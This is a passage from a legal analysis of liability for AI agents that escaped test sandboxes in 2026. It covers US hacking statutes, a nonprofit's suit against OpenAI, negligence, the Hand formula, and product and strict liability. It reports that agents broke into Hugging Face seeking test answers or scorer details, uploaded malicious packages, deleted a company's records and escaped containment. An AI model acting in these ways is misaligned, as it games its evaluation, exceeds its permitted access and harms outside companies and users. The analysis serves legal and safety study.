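Hugging Face could sue under the CFAA without waiting for a prosecutor. It would have to show a violation of the statute, including intentional access, but only on the balance of probabilities. It would also have to show one of several aggravating factors, such as a threat to public health or a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

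Hugging Face should easily meet the $5,000 threshold. Under the text on govinfo, "loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, assessing the damage and restoring systems, which covers most of Hugging Face's cleanup. The owners of the 15 systems that installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package might find the threshold harder to meet individually, but the statute allows losses to more than one person to count towards the total, so they might reach it together.

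A plaintiff who relies on financial loss can recover only economic damages and must sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. Hugging Face, which locked out the agents on July 13, therefore has until about July 2028 to sue.

The statute also bars civil claims for "the negligent design or manufacture" of hardware or software, and OpenAI could argue that this covers a complaint about an insecure sandbox. A victim would need to base its claim on the intrusion and attribute the intrusion to OpenAI. Comparing the AI agent to an employee may help, but trial courts have disagreed on whether an employer is liable under the CFAA for a violation by its staff. A federal court in New Hampshire refused to allow such a claim against a medical centre in 2001, while one in Illinois allowed a claim by the brokerage Charles Schwab in 2005.

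### The policy on good-faith research

Companies might hope for protection from a 2022 Justice Department policy on security researchers, who look for flaws in other people's systems so that someone can fix them. This work can technically be hacking, and the policy directs prosecutors to decline such cases. Bailey helped develop the department's approach.

A capability evaluation is security research in a broad sense, but the Department of Justice's policy defines the term more narrowly. The person must access the computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith, and the activity must be "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". The person must also use the resulting information mainly to improve the security of the kind of device or service involved, or of its users.

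The tests inside the sandbox fit much of the policy, but OpenAI needs no protection for attacking its own machines. The break-in at Hugging Face fits badly, because the agents were looking for test answers or information about the scorer. Nobody had set them to look for flaws in Hugging Face's platform, and they didn't use what they found to make it safer. OpenAI could argue that the whole experiment was research and that the sandbox was meant to avoid harm. But the policy also depends on what the defendant intended, and OpenAI would have to explain how it intended to do research there while maintaining that it never intended to access Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI would do better to rely on the department's separate knowledge requirement.

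Anthropic's Opus 4.7 case is similar. The agents were looking for a flag belonging to a fictional company, and deleting a real company's records served no research purpose.

Some of the manual's other factors would favour prosecution. Prosecutors should consider whether a case involves a new area of criminal activity or a novel technique, because deterrence may then matter more. The policy also gives companies no enforceable rights and "has no effect on civil CFAA" claims, according to Mondaq's *DOJ revises CFAA charging policy to provide clarity for cybersecurity research*. The victim could therefore sue even a company that met the definition.

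### California's statute and the nonprofit's suit

California's hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (section 502 of the Penal Code), fits the case of an escaped agent somewhat better than the CFAA does. One of its offences covers a person who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes one "to be accessed". A company that starts an agent arguably causes whatever access follows. The statute also treats a person who causes access to a computer "by any means" from another jurisdiction as having accessed it personally.

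Most of the offences require a lack of permission, but introducing a "computer contaminant" doesn't, according to Justia's *CACI No. 1812. Comprehensive Computer Data and Access Fraud Act*, a model jury instruction. The malicious dataset the agents uploaded to Hugging Face might qualify as a contaminant. An owner of a computer or data who suffers damage or loss can sue, as Nossaman's *Strategies for Businesses Protecting Electronic Data within California* explains, and the loss doesn't have to reach $5,000.

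The words "causes to be accessed" make it easier to attribute the agents' act to OpenAI, but the company must still have caused the access knowingly. The more natural reading is that a defendant must know that someone else's computer is being accessed, though a claimant might argue that it is enough that OpenAI knowingly started the agents.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, is trying to get a court to decide this. It sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. The suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

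LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 by accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing access to them, taking or using data, and introducing a contaminant. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. According to Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026), LASST also alleges that the agents knowingly accessed the systems and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

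Courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but it is hard to prove. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If California's courts apply a similar test, LASST will need evidence that somebody deliberately avoided finding out. Showing that OpenAI let the evaluation continue after the alert on June 27 won't be enough on its own. OpenAI's staff investigated that day and made repairs in early July, which looks more like misjudging a problem than avoiding it.

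Another difficulty for the suit is that LASST doesn't own any of the computers, so it can't sue directly under section 502. It relies instead on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private plaintiffs challenge business practices that break other laws, but only if they lost money or property as a result. LASST says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public on the breach, and that it has given three such briefings.

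California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna over staff time spent responding to one of Aetna's policies. Only time spent countering the practice counts, not time spent preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI could argue that briefing people on AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work, so LASST didn't divert any staff time. LASST would presumably reply that its staff had other projects planned. The attorney general, who sued OpenAI separately in November, doesn't need to show this kind of loss.

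LASST is asking for an injunction, not damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorization, including through its agents. The word "knowingly" would limit its usefulness. If the July breach wasn't a knowing violation of section 502, the injunction wouldn't have prohibited it either.

LASST also challenges the practices that led to the breach, arguing that OpenAI acted unlawfully and unfairly by disabling cyber safeguards and giving agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. A court might prohibit these practices as "unfair" if they threaten serious public harm, without proof that anyone knew of a particular break-in. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that an injunction could push the whole industry to change how it develops models. But a judge may be reluctant to supervise a laboratory's test design under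 such a general standard, and OpenAI can point to the changes it has made since July.

OpenAI called the breach a serious incident but said the suit was "completely without merit". As of early December 2026, the court doesn't appear to have ruled on any part of the case. On November 12, four other nonprofits sued under the same unfair competition law, asking for a freeze on frontier AI development, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

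Hugging Face could sue under section 502 itself, which would avoid the problem of standing. Whitmer called the company "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said there were structural reasons for its inaction. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for computing power and the agents' traces, so it may prefer to negotiate.

### Trespass and the British statute

Hugging Face could also sue for trespass to chattels, an old tort that protects personal property from intentional interference. Judges have applied it to computers since the 1990s. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court limited it to cases in which the defendant damages a computer or impairs how it works. The court rejected Intel's claim over a former employee's mass emails because they had distracted staff without harming the machines.

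The agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's workers and forced the company to rebuild machines, so Hugging Face has a much better trespass case than Intel did. An intruder that only copied data and left the systems working normally might not be liable for trespass.

Trespass requires less knowledge than the hacking statutes. A person who deliberately uses someone else's property can be liable even after honestly mistaking it for their own. If a court attributed the agents' acts to Anthropic, the models' belief that they were in a simulation would therefore be a poor defence. Interference must still be intentional, and nobody at either company intended it. Comparing the agents to employees is most useful here, because employers are routinely liable for intentional torts that their staff commit in the course of their work. If a court rejects that comparison, the victim would have to rely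 on negligence.

In Britain, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers a person who causes a computer to perform a function in order to gain unauthorised access to a program or data. That could describe starting an agent, but the person must intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Section 3 covers people who recklessly impair a computer, if they know the act is unauthorised. The Act creates only criminal offences, so a victim would have to claim compensation under other law.

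Staff at the UK AI Security Institute gave their agent its internet connection, so they couldn't say, as Anthropic does of its own agent, that they were unaware of the connection. A prosecutor would still have to show that the staff intended the agent to enter systems it had no permission to use.

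## Negligence claims against a laboratory

To win a negligence claim, a hacked company must prove that the laboratory owed it a duty of care, that the laboratory breached this duty by taking less than reasonable care, that the breach caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of damage. The company doesn't have to prove that anyone at the laboratory knew or intended that an agent would break in. Mondaq's *When AI becomes the hacker*, by lawyers who advise on data breaches, suggests that negligence may fit the Hugging Face case better than hacking law. OpenAI chose to switch off safety classifiers and run models with offensive abilities in an environment that failed to contain them.

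Each US state has its own negligence law. The rules below come mainly from California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, though a court might apply the law of the victim's state.

### Duty and purely financial loss

Under section 1714 of California's Civil Code, people and companies are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. The duty doesn't depend on a contract, so a laboratory can owe it to strangers on the internet whom a test foreseeably endangers. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung imagined a company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm. The worm escapes from the test environment and damages property around the world. They thought it plausible that the company would be liable under existing law.

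Courts are much less willing to award compensation for "pure economic loss", where carelessness costs somebody money without injuring a person or damaging property. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses near Los Angeles that had lost customers when a leak from a gas storage site drove residents away. The leak hadn't damaged the businesses' property, and the judges worried that allowing such claims could let an almost unlimited number of people sue over one accident.

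This is a serious problem for a hacked company, which may spend most of its money on staff time, forensic specialists and downtime. It can usually recover these costs if they follow from damage to its property, but not if they are its only loss. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan describes a hypothetical model that repeatedly gets into a company's online database. The model destroys nothing, but the company has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law currently offers this company no redress.

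Hugging Face, which had to rebuild machines, could argue that the agents damaged its property and that it had to investigate as a result. OpenAI could reply that the hardware still works. Courts have disagreed about whether software and data count as property for this purpose. The argument is stronger for the company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted than for Hugging Face, and it is weak for a victim whose data an agent only copied.

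California makes an exception when the two sides have a "special relationship", which depends partly on whether the defendant's dealings were meant to affect the plaintiff. OpenAI didn't mean its test to involve Hugging Face. But OpenAI was also Hugging Face's customer, so Hugging Face might have a contract claim if its terms forbid intrusions, and the rule on financial loss wouldn't block that claim.

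Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a new duty for developers to take care that their agents don't do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. In the database case, a court would take the content of that duty from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One argument for the duty is that a developer creates the agent and its tendency to misbehave, whereas an employer only hires an employee. In 2023 New York's highest court allowed a claim against the investment bank PJT Partners for carelessly supervising an employee who had defrauded outsiders, even though the loss was purely financial. The court emphasised that the bank knew, or should have known, that this employee was at special risk of committing fraud.

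A victim of the July breach could make the same point about agents that had already broken rules in May and June. However, no court appears to have extended the duty to AI agents in this way. Ramakrishnan also mainly discusses agents that a developer releases, though it would be odd to require care over a released agent but not an escaped one. Without the new duty, claims for investigation costs alone will probably fail.

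### Foreseeability, custom and a laboratory's own promises

A victim must show that the laboratory should have foreseen the general kind of harm, here an agent leaving its sandbox and entering an outsider's computers. There were outside warnings in addition to OpenAI's own alerts. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes by escaping from sandboxes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI was one of four companies that contributed information to the report.

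*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, mentions media reports that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to such incidents. OpenAI's investigation later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If OpenAI knew this before July, it would struggle to argue that the agents' behaviour was unforeseeable.

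OpenAI could respond that a model's gaining internet access did not make a coordinated attack on another company foreseeable. IAPS describes an earlier case in which Claude Mythos Preview escaped its sandbox because a simulated user had told it to, but then did not interfere with outsiders. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because liability seems unfair. OpenAI's defence might have worked for an accident in April, but it is much weaker for the tests that the company restarted on July 7.

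Courts then compare the defendant's precautions with what others in the industry do. Failing to follow a common safety practice is strong evidence of negligence, but following one isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

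AI companies could argue that their industry mostly reviewed transcripts after a test, and often only a sample of them. A claimant would probably point instead to the custom of security companies, which isolate the malicious software they study. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called constant monitoring of agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" (Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, 2026). Delangue is not neutral, but a jury might well agree with him. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks negligence is harder to prove while norms of AI safety are still emerging (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*).

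A laboratory's published safety policies can partly make up for the lack of settled norms. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns companies that plaintiffs may cite internal AI policies and even aspirational public statements as evidence of the standard of care. A laboratory that has promised to monitor its riskiest tests live will struggle to convince a jury that this was unreasonable to expect. This gives companies a reason to promise less, so Hogan Lovells advises them to adopt realistic policies and show that they follow them.

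After the breach, OpenAI decided to restrict network access during tests and isolate risky projects, according to CyberScoop. Courts generally don't let plaintiffs use such changes to prove negligence, because defendants might otherwise delay making them. But many courts do admit a company's own investigation of what went wrong.

### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand proposed a test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. The test requires a precaution when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L. Precautions seldom remove a risk completely, so it is more exact to compare the burden with the expected loss that the precaution prevents.

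Suppose a laboratory is planning a series of hacking tests, and an escape would cost outsiders $20 million. The laboratory is considering two precautions. Live monitoring, with someone on duty who can stop a run, costs $40,000 and halves the expected loss. Full isolation from the internet costs $400,000, mostly in engineering time and delay, and reduces the expected loss by 90%. These figures and the probabilities in the table are invented.

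| | Before any known escape | After a first incident |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of an escape that harms outsiders | 0.5% | 5% |
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Loss prevented by live monitoring (cost $40,000) | $50,000, so it is due | $500,000, so it is due |
| Loss prevented by full isolation (cost $400,000) | $90,000, so it is not due | $900,000, so it is due |

The incident changes the probability of harm that a reasonable company would estimate, although the agents may be no more dangerous than before. This matters because courts judge a defendant by what it knew or should have known at the time. In this example, reasonable care requires isolation once the estimate rises above about 2.2%. After the incident, isolation is still just worth its cost even if the laboratory already has live monitoring, because it would prevent 90% of the remaining $500,000 in expected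 harm, or $450,000.

The example also suggests that a laboratory could be negligent before anything goes wrong if it neglects a cheap precaution. For OpenAI, much depends on which event counts as the first incident. If it was the unintended internet access in May, OpenAI should have raised its estimate well before July 7. If it was the breach, the company can argue that it had no reason to pay for full isolation until afterwards.

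Both sides would dispute the numbers. A laboratory could count lost realism as part of the burden of isolation, since some evaluators think tests need controlled internet access. It could also argue that L should exclude purely financial losses, for which it owes no duty. Excluding those losses would make precautions look less worthwhile than they are to society. Juries seldom see such a calculation. Under California's standard instructions, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, so the formula mainly helps lawyers and judges organise the argument.

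### Causation and shared fault

The victim must next show that reasonable care would probably have prevented the harm. Herbosch compares causation in AI cases to medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient. Causation is easier to show in the Hugging Face case, because logs record most of the agents' steps and OpenAI found that its production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. But flagging it would have prevented harm only if someone had then stopped the agents, and staff had let the evaluation continue after an alert in June.

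OpenAI would probably reply that the agents escaped through a flaw in JFrog's software that nobody had known about. A court no longer holds the original wrongdoer responsible if a later event is a "superseding cause", meaning one that is extraordinary enough to relieve the wrongdoer of liability. The flaw doesn't fit this description well, because it was already in the software when the test began. Companies also use sandboxes partly because software has unknown flaws, and OpenAI had told these agents to practise exploiting flaws. Dubach notes in an analysis of the breach that the agents were allowed to use the software, which became their path to the internet. The claimant could therefore accept that OpenAI couldn't have known about the flaw and still blame the company for relying on a single shared service that agents had already broken into.

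Nor can a defendant in California treat the agents' own choices as a superseding cause, because section 1714.46 rules out blaming an AI's autonomy.

OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* describes agents that reportedly used compromised credentials as well as weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. Users had left some of those credentials in a public dataset, which isn't necessarily Hugging Face's fault. Credential theft is also a very common way of breaking into a company, so a court is unlikely to consider it extraordinary. In most states, a victim's carelessness reduces its compensation in proportion to its share of the fault. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, still deny compensation to a plaintiff who was at all careless.

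Suppose, again with invented figures, that Hugging Face proved recoverable losses of $5 million, and that a jury assigned 70% of the fault to OpenAI, 20% to Hugging Face and 10% to JFrog. Hugging Face's share of the fault would reduce its recovery to $4 million. Under California's rule for economic losses, it could collect the whole $4 million from OpenAI, which could then try to recover JFrog's $500,000 share from JFrog unless their contract prevented it.

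The same rule matters when an outside evaluator made the mistake, because the victim can collect from the laboratory even if the evaluator has little money. Anthropic attributed its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had inadvertently given one of Meta's models internet access, and Irregular did not immediately respond to a request for comment. A laboratory that hires an evaluator can still be negligent, for instance by not checking the connection or not limiting where the agent may look. The evaluator may be negligent too. Ramakrishnan sees a compelling case for liability when a for-profit testing firm's failures are egregious, but suggests that nonprofit safety testers should perhaps be immune.

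### Small losses and missing plaintiffs

Fifteen real systems installed the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded. If an owner spent $5,000 on checking and cleaning one of them, suing would make no financial sense, because American plaintiffs normally pay their own lawyers even when they win, and this case would also need expert witnesses. The owners could sue together, but fifteen is probably too few for a class action. Some owners may never learn that an AI agent was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues anticipated in 2024.

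Negligence requires actual damage, so a near miss gives nobody a claim. When an OpenAI agent tried and failed to get onto the internet on May 8, the company received a useful warning but owed no damages. METR's view that the July attack could have done more harm wouldn't increase Hugging Face's compensation either. A careless laboratory that avoids causing damage by luck therefore pays no damages, although its next test may be just as dangerous.

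Independent Tribune lists other potential plaintiffs, such as employees, shareholders and customers whose data an agent exposed. Customers would have trouble showing a loss unless somebody misused their data, and shareholders would have to show that the breach reduced the value of their company.

Hugging Face had the most publicised losses of any victim but doesn't appear to have sued as of early December 2026. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, reports that CNN asked Delangue in a July 31 interview about legal action if OpenAI refused the request for computing power. Delangue answered "We don't want to", explaining that the company was a "tiny startup" of about 200 people without the legal resources or the will for litigation, and that AI needed more collaboration. Delangue also called OpenAI a good partner and said that their conversations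 were going well. Novak took these comments as a hint that Hugging Face wasn't big enough to fight a frontier developer in court.

Hugging Face could also ask for more in negotiations than a court would award. Damages would cover only the losses it could prove, which are probably far below $100 million, and wouldn't include the agents' traces. According to TechSpot's *Hugging Face CEO isn't suing OpenAI*, Delangue wanted the computing power for developers and researchers to build security tools, and OpenAI had not publicly agreed to provide either the computing power or the traces. A suit would also let OpenAI's lawyers examine Hugging Face's security, which the company might want to avoid because it hosts other people's code and data.

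Delangue seems sure that OpenAI was at fault. In CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), a television interview from August 2, he said that OpenAI's engineers had built an autonomous system and "made some mistakes", and compared it to a dishwasher that leaks or has the wrong product in it. His account is close to a description of negligence. Hugging Face still has time to sue, but if the two companies settle privately, no court will decide what reasonable care in a test requires. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims end in settlement, which slows the development of the law.

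### Whether negligence suits are enough

Some officials and commentators would rely heavily on liability. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told a House committee in September that "the best way to guarantee safety" was to make developers liable for what they build. In *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, Uren (2026) describes the hacking incidents as closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. Calo thinks negligence law can push AI companies to strengthen their testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

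Negligence law, like hacking law, covers tests of models that are never released. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts can decide case by case what care was due, without waiting for a regulator to update its rules. But they conclude that tort law should supplement regulation and can't replace it.

One reason is that courts usually judge individual precautions. A plaintiff points to something the laboratory should have done, such as watching the logs, and the jury decides whether a careful company would have done it. Courts seldom consider whether the laboratory should have run the test at all, or should have used a thousand agents instead of tens of thousands. The economist Steven Shavell made this point about negligence in general in 1980. A driver who takes due care on every trip has no legal reason to drive less, although each trip adds some risk.

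The problem is worse if even careful tests can fail. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents won't escape from their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent escapes. A laboratory that took every reasonable precaution would then owe nothing for the escapes that still happened, so it would have little financial reason to consider them when deciding how many tests to run.

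A plaintiff could argue that the decision to run the tests was itself negligent. This argument is strongest for the July 7 restart, because OpenAI could have waited until it understood why its agents were using the message board, and a jury could find that a careful company would have done so. It would be harder to persuade a jury that OpenAI shouldn't test hacking ability at all, because these tests also help protect the public.

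The other main weakness is that the defendant holds most of the evidence. Hugging Face's logs can't show why OpenAI's staff restarted the evaluation. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary, complains that OpenAI's technical report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning by the company's models or employees. A lawsuit would let Hugging Face demand documents and question staff under oath, but it would have to commit to an expensive case before seeing that evidence. It would also need experts to explain the records. Ramakrishnan observes that many of the best-qualified people used to work at the laboratories, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

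Judges can reduce this burden by letting a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault without examining the car's data. Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for AI. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, such as hacking, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

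Inferring negligence from an accident is reasonable when accidents of that kind normally result from negligence. But if no laboratory can guarantee containment, an escape is weaker evidence that the laboratory was careless. The inference would be stronger for Anthropic, where a simple check could have revealed the open internet connection, than for OpenAI, whose agents got out through an unknown flaw.

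Liability could make the evidence problem worse. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that outsiders poorly understand, and concludes that regulation before harm occurs is urgently needed. Anthropic's first review missed its January break-in, and the company found it only because it kept searching. Nobody had complained, and a company more worried about damages could have stopped searching in July.

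## Strict liability, product liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a victim has to show that the defendant's activity or product caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless. A company hacked by an escaped agent would therefore avoid the most expensive part of a negligence case, finding out what the laboratory's staff knew and what they should have done. Laboratories would also have to pay for harm from escapes that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

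Strict liability already applies to defective products, unusually dangerous activities and wild animals. None of these rules clearly covers an AI test, so much of the debate is about new rules.

### Product liability without a sale

In most American states, a company that sells or distributes a defective product is liable for the harm it causes, even to bystanders who never bought it. Ramakrishnan points out that this rule doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally, and he includes models that escape from their test environments in that group. The rule also doesn't cover a model that a developer gives to a trusted outsider for testing, which is close to Anthropic's arrangement with Irregular.

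OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face breach. But no customer was using the copies that took part in the attack, and those copies ran without the commercial version's safeguards. A claimant would have to argue that selling one version makes OpenAI liable for a defect in another that it did not sell. The JFrog software whose flaw let the agents out is the clearest example of a distributed product in this case, so product liability may be a bigger threat to JFrog than to OpenAI.

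Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In 2023, a California court refused to treat social media platforms as products, although it let negligence claims against them continue. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product.

Judges could extend product liability to internal use, as they have extended it from sales to leases, although a lease still transfers the product to someone else. Ramakrishnan warns that a wider extension would have side effects. Everyone in a product's chain of distribution is normally liable for its defects, so if a commercial motive no longer mattered, a hobbyist who built an app on a free model could be liable too.

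Even if product liability applied, its usual test would suit these cases poorly. California's standard jury instructions have jurors weigh the benefits of a product's design against its risks and consider whether a safer design was feasible. An agent in a hacking test is supposed to be good at hacking, and many of the failures in 2026 were in the sandboxes, the prompts and the monitoring. Negligence law deals more directly with how a test is set up and run.

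### The European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, so it does not cover the summer's incidents.

A developer has a defence under the directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. This would protect many prototypes that never leave the laboratory. However, the directive defines putting into service as the first use of a product in the Union "in the course of a commercial activity", and it treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer. A claimant could therefore argue that a developer puts a product into service by testing it at a European office. Unlike the AI Act, the directive does not expressly exclude testing.

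Winning that argument would help few victims of a hacking agent, because only individuals, not companies, can claim. They can recover for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for data used for professional purposes or property used only for professional purposes. Someone whose family photographs an agent deleted could claim, but Hugging Face and the company whose records Claude Opus 4.7 deleted could not. An individual whose data an agent only copied would have to rely on data protection law.

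In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have kept the requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company hacked by an escaped agent must therefore rely mainly on its own country's tort law.

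### Abnormally dangerous activities

The American rule on "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting, fits internal tests better than product liability does because it doesn't require a product or a sale. Under section 519 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law, anyone who carries on such an activity is liable for the harm it causes to other people, their land or their movable property, even if they took the utmost care. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify, and California's courts use them.

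Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts seldom apply this rule to a company that has sold a dangerous object to someone else. This would be a problem for claimants harmed by a released model, but not for those harmed during a test, because the developer still controls and uses the model itself.

The first factors are the degree of risk and the likely size of the harm. Anthropic's first search found about one incident per 47,000 runs. The risk per run is small, but the risk that a whole testing programme will harm somebody is considerable. The harm so far has been fairly modest, so a claimant would have to persuade the court that the next escape could be much worse.

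Another factor is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, reasoning that negligence law was adequate because care could prevent such leaks. Anthropic's cases are similar because somebody could have checked the internet connection. OpenAI might answer a negligence claim by arguing that no reasonable precaution would have stopped its agents, but that argument would strengthen the case for calling the tests abnormally dangerous.

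Courts also consider how common the activity is. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many more developers, which would make it harder to call frontier development uncommon. Under the later *Restatement (Third)*, an activity in common usage can't be abnormally dangerous at all. But a court could define the activity more narrowly, as running large numbers of hacking agents without production safeguards, which will probably remain specialist work. In *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948), poisonous gas escaped from a basement an exterminator was fumigating and injured a man who worked in the building. California's Supreme Court imposed strict liability because, although exterminators often used the gas, few other people did.

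The location of the activity also matters, since storing explosives in a desert is safer than storing them in a city. For a hacking test, the relevant location is probably the network. Running the test on machines with no outside connection is like storing explosives in the desert, but OpenAI's agents shared a service that had a route to the internet.

The last factor, the activity's value to the community, helps laboratories most. Their tests show whether a model is too dangerous to release, so a judge may not want to apply strict liability to that work the way courts apply it to blasting.

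A court could reasonably decide either way, but a claim would probably fail under present law, mainly because judges rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. Even a successful claimant might recover very little. Section 519 is limited to harm to people and physical property, so a victim whose data an agent only copied would face much the same difficulty as in negligence.

### Wild animals and escaping water

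Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a tiger's owner who doesn't lock the cage is responsible for what the tiger does, because the owner knew it could do something bad. Nelson wasn't sure that AI models are tigers without locks, but he thought the comparison was "a decent framework".

An unlocked cage is an example of negligence, but the keeper of a wild animal such as a tiger is liable for the harm its dangerous nature causes, however good the cage was. The traditional rule for dogs may be a better comparison. It makes an owner strictly liable only if the owner knew or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous, for example because it had bitten someone before. Applied to AI, that rule would cover a model that had already attacked outsiders. But a developer may replace a model with a new version within weeks, and a court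 would have to decide whether the new version counted as the same model under this rule.

In an online discussion titled *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one participant objected that AI is a machine and that the law doesn't impose strict liability when machines malfunction. Another replied that a tractor sent to plant seeds doesn't break into the neighbour's shed to steal some. This is a good reply, because strict liability for animals makes sense partly since they act by themselves in ways their keepers can't fully control. The comparison with animals is weaker on public benefit, because a safety test may protect many people, while keeping a tiger at home does little for anyone but its owner. American law sometimes exempts officials from strict liability when they keep dangerous animals as part of a public duty, and government testers might ask for the same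 exemption.

Under the English rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), a person who brings something dangerous onto land is liable if it escapes and causes harm, even if they were not at fault. A mill owner had hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water burst through old shafts into a neighbour's mine. The House of Lords held the owner liable even though only the contractors had been careless. The case looks promising for victims of an escaped AI agent, especially because a laboratory that blamed its evaluator would be in much the same position as the mill owner.

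English judges have since greatly narrowed the rule. The claimant must have an interest in the affected land, which a company renting cloud servers usually lacks. The dangerous thing itself must also escape. In *Stannard v Gore* (2012), a fire spread from a store of tyres to the property next door, and the Court of Appeal found no liability under the rule because the tyres had stayed where they were. OpenAI's models likewise stayed on its own computers and sent commands to other people's computers. The rule is therefore unlikely to help a hacked company, although legislators could adopt the principle behind it.

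### A strict rule for agents under test

Legislators could make a developer pay for any harm its agents cause to outsiders during a test. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, supports strict liability for frontier AI more generally. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent". In those cases a court can't point to a precaution the developer should have taken, so a negligence claim fails.

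Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead with a dangerous activity can itself be negligent. In 2014, for instance, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury would also have little sympathy for a developer that released a model it knew it couldn't control. This argument is convincing for releases but less so for tests, which a jury may well find reasonable. Strict liability would therefore matter more for tests than for releases.

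Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a company may hold back a model's useful abilities if it pays for all the harm the model does but receives only part of the benefit. It might, for example, stop a chatbot from answering ordinary questions about medicine doses. This objection is also weaker for internal tests, because an agent under test has no customers who would lose those abilities.

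A new rule should probably cover the cost of investigating a break-in even when the agent damaged nothing, because many victims have no other loss. It should also specify who pays when a contractor runs the test. The simplest option is to require the developer to pay the victim and then let it recover the contractor's share. For the owners of the 15 systems that installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, suing would make sense only if they could also recover something more, such as a fixed minimum payment or their legal fees.

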